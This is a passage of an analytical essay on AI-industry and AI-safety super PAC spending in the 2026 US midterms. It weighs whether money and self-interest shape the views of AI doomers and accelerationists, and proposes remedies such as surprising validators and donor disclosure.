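| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Largest single target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Public First's figure in the first row is the sum of the totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which cover its Democratic and Republican arms. The reported totals and the win counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. The reported totals may be higher because they include state races and advertising about issues. Some money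 may also be counted twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by mid-October, including $47 million to other committees, which could then spend it again.

Neither network represents people who want AI development to stop. NDTV Profit calls both "unabashed promoters of AI", and MIRI would halt Anthropic's work as well as OpenAI's.

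### The Bores race and the November elections

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

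The spending may still have worked as a warning. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety. But Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against this kind of spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI's employees also objected strongly to the Bores campaign, and Brockman then dropped a plan to give another $25 million, telling staff it was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

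Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

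The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Nearly half of the money came from a new committee that spent on no other candidate, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots.

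Two thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. This doesn't mean the doomers had persuaded them, since much of the campaign was about data centres and jobs, and Democrats did well in general. But the elections made it riskier for a politician to side with the AI industry.

Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. He may always have favoured them, though his position also matched that of most voters. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who won with $1.1 million in support from the network, wants "federal guardrails".

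### Party lines

Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It spent the rest opposing Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans. Its main donors lean further right in their other giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, most of it to Republicans. In the filings, Public First's Republican arm accounts for about 30% of the group's spending.

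Many Democrats now see AI regulation as their issue. Karthik Ganapathy, whose group Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, said in Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, "I'd rather be us than them." If opposition to AI regulation becomes a test of loyalty to Trump, a Republican who starts to fear AI will have to fall out with colleagues as well as change their mind. A Democrat who decides the fears are exaggerated could face the same trouble.

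The right is divided over AI, which limits this effect. TPR describes a conflict between Trump's advisers, who mostly want faster AI, and populist supporters such as Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has also distanced himself from Trump's position. A Republican who wants limits on AI therefore has allies in the party, though few of them are doomers.

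### Attacks and social costs

Politicians attack the other side because they expect their own supporters to enjoy it. In his victory speech, Georgia senator Jon Ossoff accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while they warned that their own product might cause extinction. He won easily, but that doesn't show that such attacks won him votes.

Writers have the same temptation. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes how Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres quoted Geoffrey Hinton as saying that AI replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out his last 14 words, which said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström calls the cut malicious. Whatever the motive, it gave sympathetic readers an opponent who was easier to dislike. In an adversarial collaboration, the rule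 of fair restatement would have let Hinton reject the shortened version.

People also hide doubts from their own side. According to Häggström, AI safety researchers hardly dared to propose slowing AI down until about 2022, for fear of looking like Luddites. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, calls this kind of silence "pluralistic ignorance". Each person is afraid to speak because they think they are the only one in the community who disagrees, so the community looks more united to outsiders than it is.

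Friendships, jobs and savings can all depend on the same small group. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the main effective altruist funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that many of the movement's donors grew rich as early AI researchers. Someone in that position who stopped believing in the danger could find both work and family life awkward. But such ties don't show what caused the belief, since people also choose jobs and friends that suit what they already think.

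### "Paid to be doomers"

Andreessen has called AI risk an apocalypse cult. He has also suggested that professional safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and that companies exploit their fears. An essay in the magazine Palladium says, correctly, that doomers have built "organized and well-funded movements to lobby for regulation". McHugh reports that some safety advocates say they are "not capital constrained", and Anthropic's planned stock-market listing may bring them more money. But a movement needs money whether it is right or wrong, and the accelerationists' network has plenty too.

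The more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written for their own benefit. Anthropic wants the developers of the most advanced models to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. If this cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% at one with sales of $100 million. Such rules would protect the leading companies if they applied to everyone, but much less if they exempted companies whose models posed no catastrophic risk.

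Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on chip exports, which would clearly help its business. The commercial advantage is harder to see in its request that governments be able to block the release of dangerous models, including its own. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore credible against some of Anthropic's proposals but weak against the rest.

It is also unclear how far Public First depends on Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Public First* says the company is the network's chief funder. But Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, so even after the second gift Anthropic's share was below 40%. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest, and people who demand openness from AI companies are in a poor position to defend that secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding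 them* criticises the arrangement because it lets hidden donors pay for election advertising.

None of this applies to MIRI, which would shut Anthropic down too, and Yudkowsky was warning about AI before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

Researchers worried about AI disagree with one another and revise their beliefs, which the word "cult" suggests they can't do. Their published estimates of the risk range from 5% to above 95%, and Daniel Kokotajlo has publicly changed his predicted dates. Some people in the movement do hold extreme views. McHugh writes that a few think AI might kill or enslave humanity before the November 2028 presidential election.

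### Defending investments

Critics say the accelerationists are protecting their money. The watchdog Public Citizen calls super PACs like Leading the Future "corporate supremacist", and Sledge says its backers are OpenAI's president and the company's investors. A federal framework that replaced stricter state laws would probably save their companies money.

People with the same financial interest don't always take the same side. Brockman and Amodei both help to run leading AI companies and stand to gain from their success, yet they fund opposing campaigns. The Public First network's donors also include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, who gave $250,000, $100,000 and $5,000 respectively, even though strict regulation could cost their employers a lot. AI companies can have different commercial strategies, so a cynic could still explain Amodei's position by Anthropic's reputation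 for caution, but that explanation works less well for the employees of other companies.

Even a correct account of someone's motives wouldn't settle whether they are right. Readers can judge Andreessen's worry about an enforceable ban on AI on its merits, whether or not he owns shares.

### Did the warnings create the laboratories?

The Palladium essay also accuses doomers of helping to create the danger. It argues that they inspired the founders of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by telling everyone that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful. The timing fits, since Elon Musk attended the Puerto Rico conference on AI risk in January 2015 and helped to found OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they were worried about safety.

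But DeepMind had existed since 2010, and advances in chips and neural networks were already attracting large companies. The warnings probably had more influence on who founded the laboratories, and perhaps when, than on whether anyone would build powerful AI.

If the accusation is right, it counts against the simplest charge about money. These founders feared AI before they had a fortune in it, so the fortune can't have caused the fear, though it may since have given them a reason to keep building. Häggström notes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction risk and kept racing to build AI.

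The essay predicts that governments will react in the same way, and that if doomers convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future, Washington will develop AI for the military and won't stop. The Defense Department's promise that America would remain "AI DOMINANT" suggests that officials can accept the doomers' view of AI's importance and reject their remedy. A doomer who spends a meeting explaining to accelerationists how powerful AI will be may also convince them of its importance without winning support for that remedy.

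### How much does self-interest explain?

If self-interest were the main cause of the divide, people with little at stake should agree more easily. FRI's forecasters didn't, although the superforecasters had no obvious financial reason to play down the danger. Forecasters may still want to protect a reputation for good judgement, but people can disagree about AI without a financial or political stake.

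Self-interest explains people's public positions better than their private beliefs. Brockman gave up his second donation after his employees objected, and the super PACs avoided contested seats as voters turned against AI. Company leaders' calls for a slowdown in 2026 also came when restraint had become commercially useful. Any of these people may have kept the same private P(doom) throughout.

Money and politics also affect whether agreement becomes law. Blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, which favours the side that wants fewer rules. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the network's own plan to override state laws also needs Congress. Each side can therefore block the other's plans, which gives both a reason to bargain even if neither is persuaded.

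An observer can distinguish belief from self-interest by looking for statements that go against the speaker's interests. Suppose an executive at a large AI company supports compulsory audits. If 90% of sincerely worried executives would do this, and 60% of those who cared only about profit, her support is 1.5 times as likely if she is sincere. Now suppose she supports a halt that would destroy most of the value of her shares. If 30% of sincere executives would do this, but only 2% of the others, her support is 15 times as likely if she is sincere. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to make his accusation, so he is probably sincere, though he could still be wrong.

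Researchers could also use Anthropic's listing to study what happens when people's financial stakes change. They could collect anonymous forecasts from employees before and after those employees are free to sell their shares, and compare them with forecasts from a company where employees' stakes had not changed. If estimates of the danger shifted only among people who had sold, that would be evidence that money had affected their beliefs. A gap between people's anonymous forecasts and their public statements would point to social pressure instead.

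### Remedies for distrust

A better argument won't achieve much if the listener thinks somebody has paid for it. Bristow and colleagues recommend more "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side. Like the executive's support for a halt, such agreement is persuasive because loyalty and self-interest don't easily explain it. Dean Ball, who had opposed California's safety bill, did this when he and Kokotajlo wrote in favour of transparency. Celeste Maloy, a Republican in Congress, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, but she is a slightly less surprising validator because Public First spent about $1 million to support her.

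Agreeing with an opponent isn't enough if it doesn't go against the speaker's own interests. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 2025), Amodei wrote that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about making the most of AI's helpful uses, such as in medicine. Anthropic had always said this, and it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House. It would be more surprising if Amodei named a safety rule that mainly protected big companies, or if Andreessen named an incident that had made him more afraid of AI.

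Validators also have to be people the listener already trusts, as the answers to FRI's questions about peers suggested. They can easily lose that trust, since someone who often credits the other side may start to look like a member of it. Bristow and colleagues expect more validators where people's opinions don't divide neatly into two blocs, which is another reason to worry if AI becomes a partisan issue.

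They developed this advice from the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, which the 2023 pause letter made worse. Häggström, who sides with the safety researchers, had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from the ethics camp.

The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction rests on the assumption that the amount of attention is fixed, and Häggström cites two early attempts to test this. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially during the rest of 2023, although other events could have caused the growth. In the other, an experiment, people who first learned about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive, but both suggest that the camps were competing less than they thought.

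The comparison with doomers and accelerationists is limited. A government can act against both biased hiring software and rogue AI, but it can't both speed up AI and pause it, so the rivalry over that choice is real. Other suspicions might still be exaggerated in the same way, such as the accelerationists' fear that every safety law leads to a ban. Researchers could test that fear by following the states that have passed disclosure laws to see whether stricter limits came next and whether development slowed.

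Häggström also advises arguing from the danger to people alive today. He still believes that future generations matter, but no longer likes to base his public arguments on them, because it is simpler to tell people that AI might kill them and their families. Accelerationists who say that delay would cause deaths are also talking about people alive today, so the two sides could at least argue about the same people.

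Häggström mainly hopes, though, that ethics and safety researchers will unite against accelerationists. Other alliances are possible. The sceptics' team in the Munk Debate paired Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, with Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist. The alliance Häggström wants might end the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers, but uniting them against a common enemy would give accelerationists even less reason to trust either group.

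Donor disclosure would be a more even-handed start. Public First Action keeps its donors secret, and so does Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future. The two groups could agree to publish their donor lists on the same day without conceding anything about AI.
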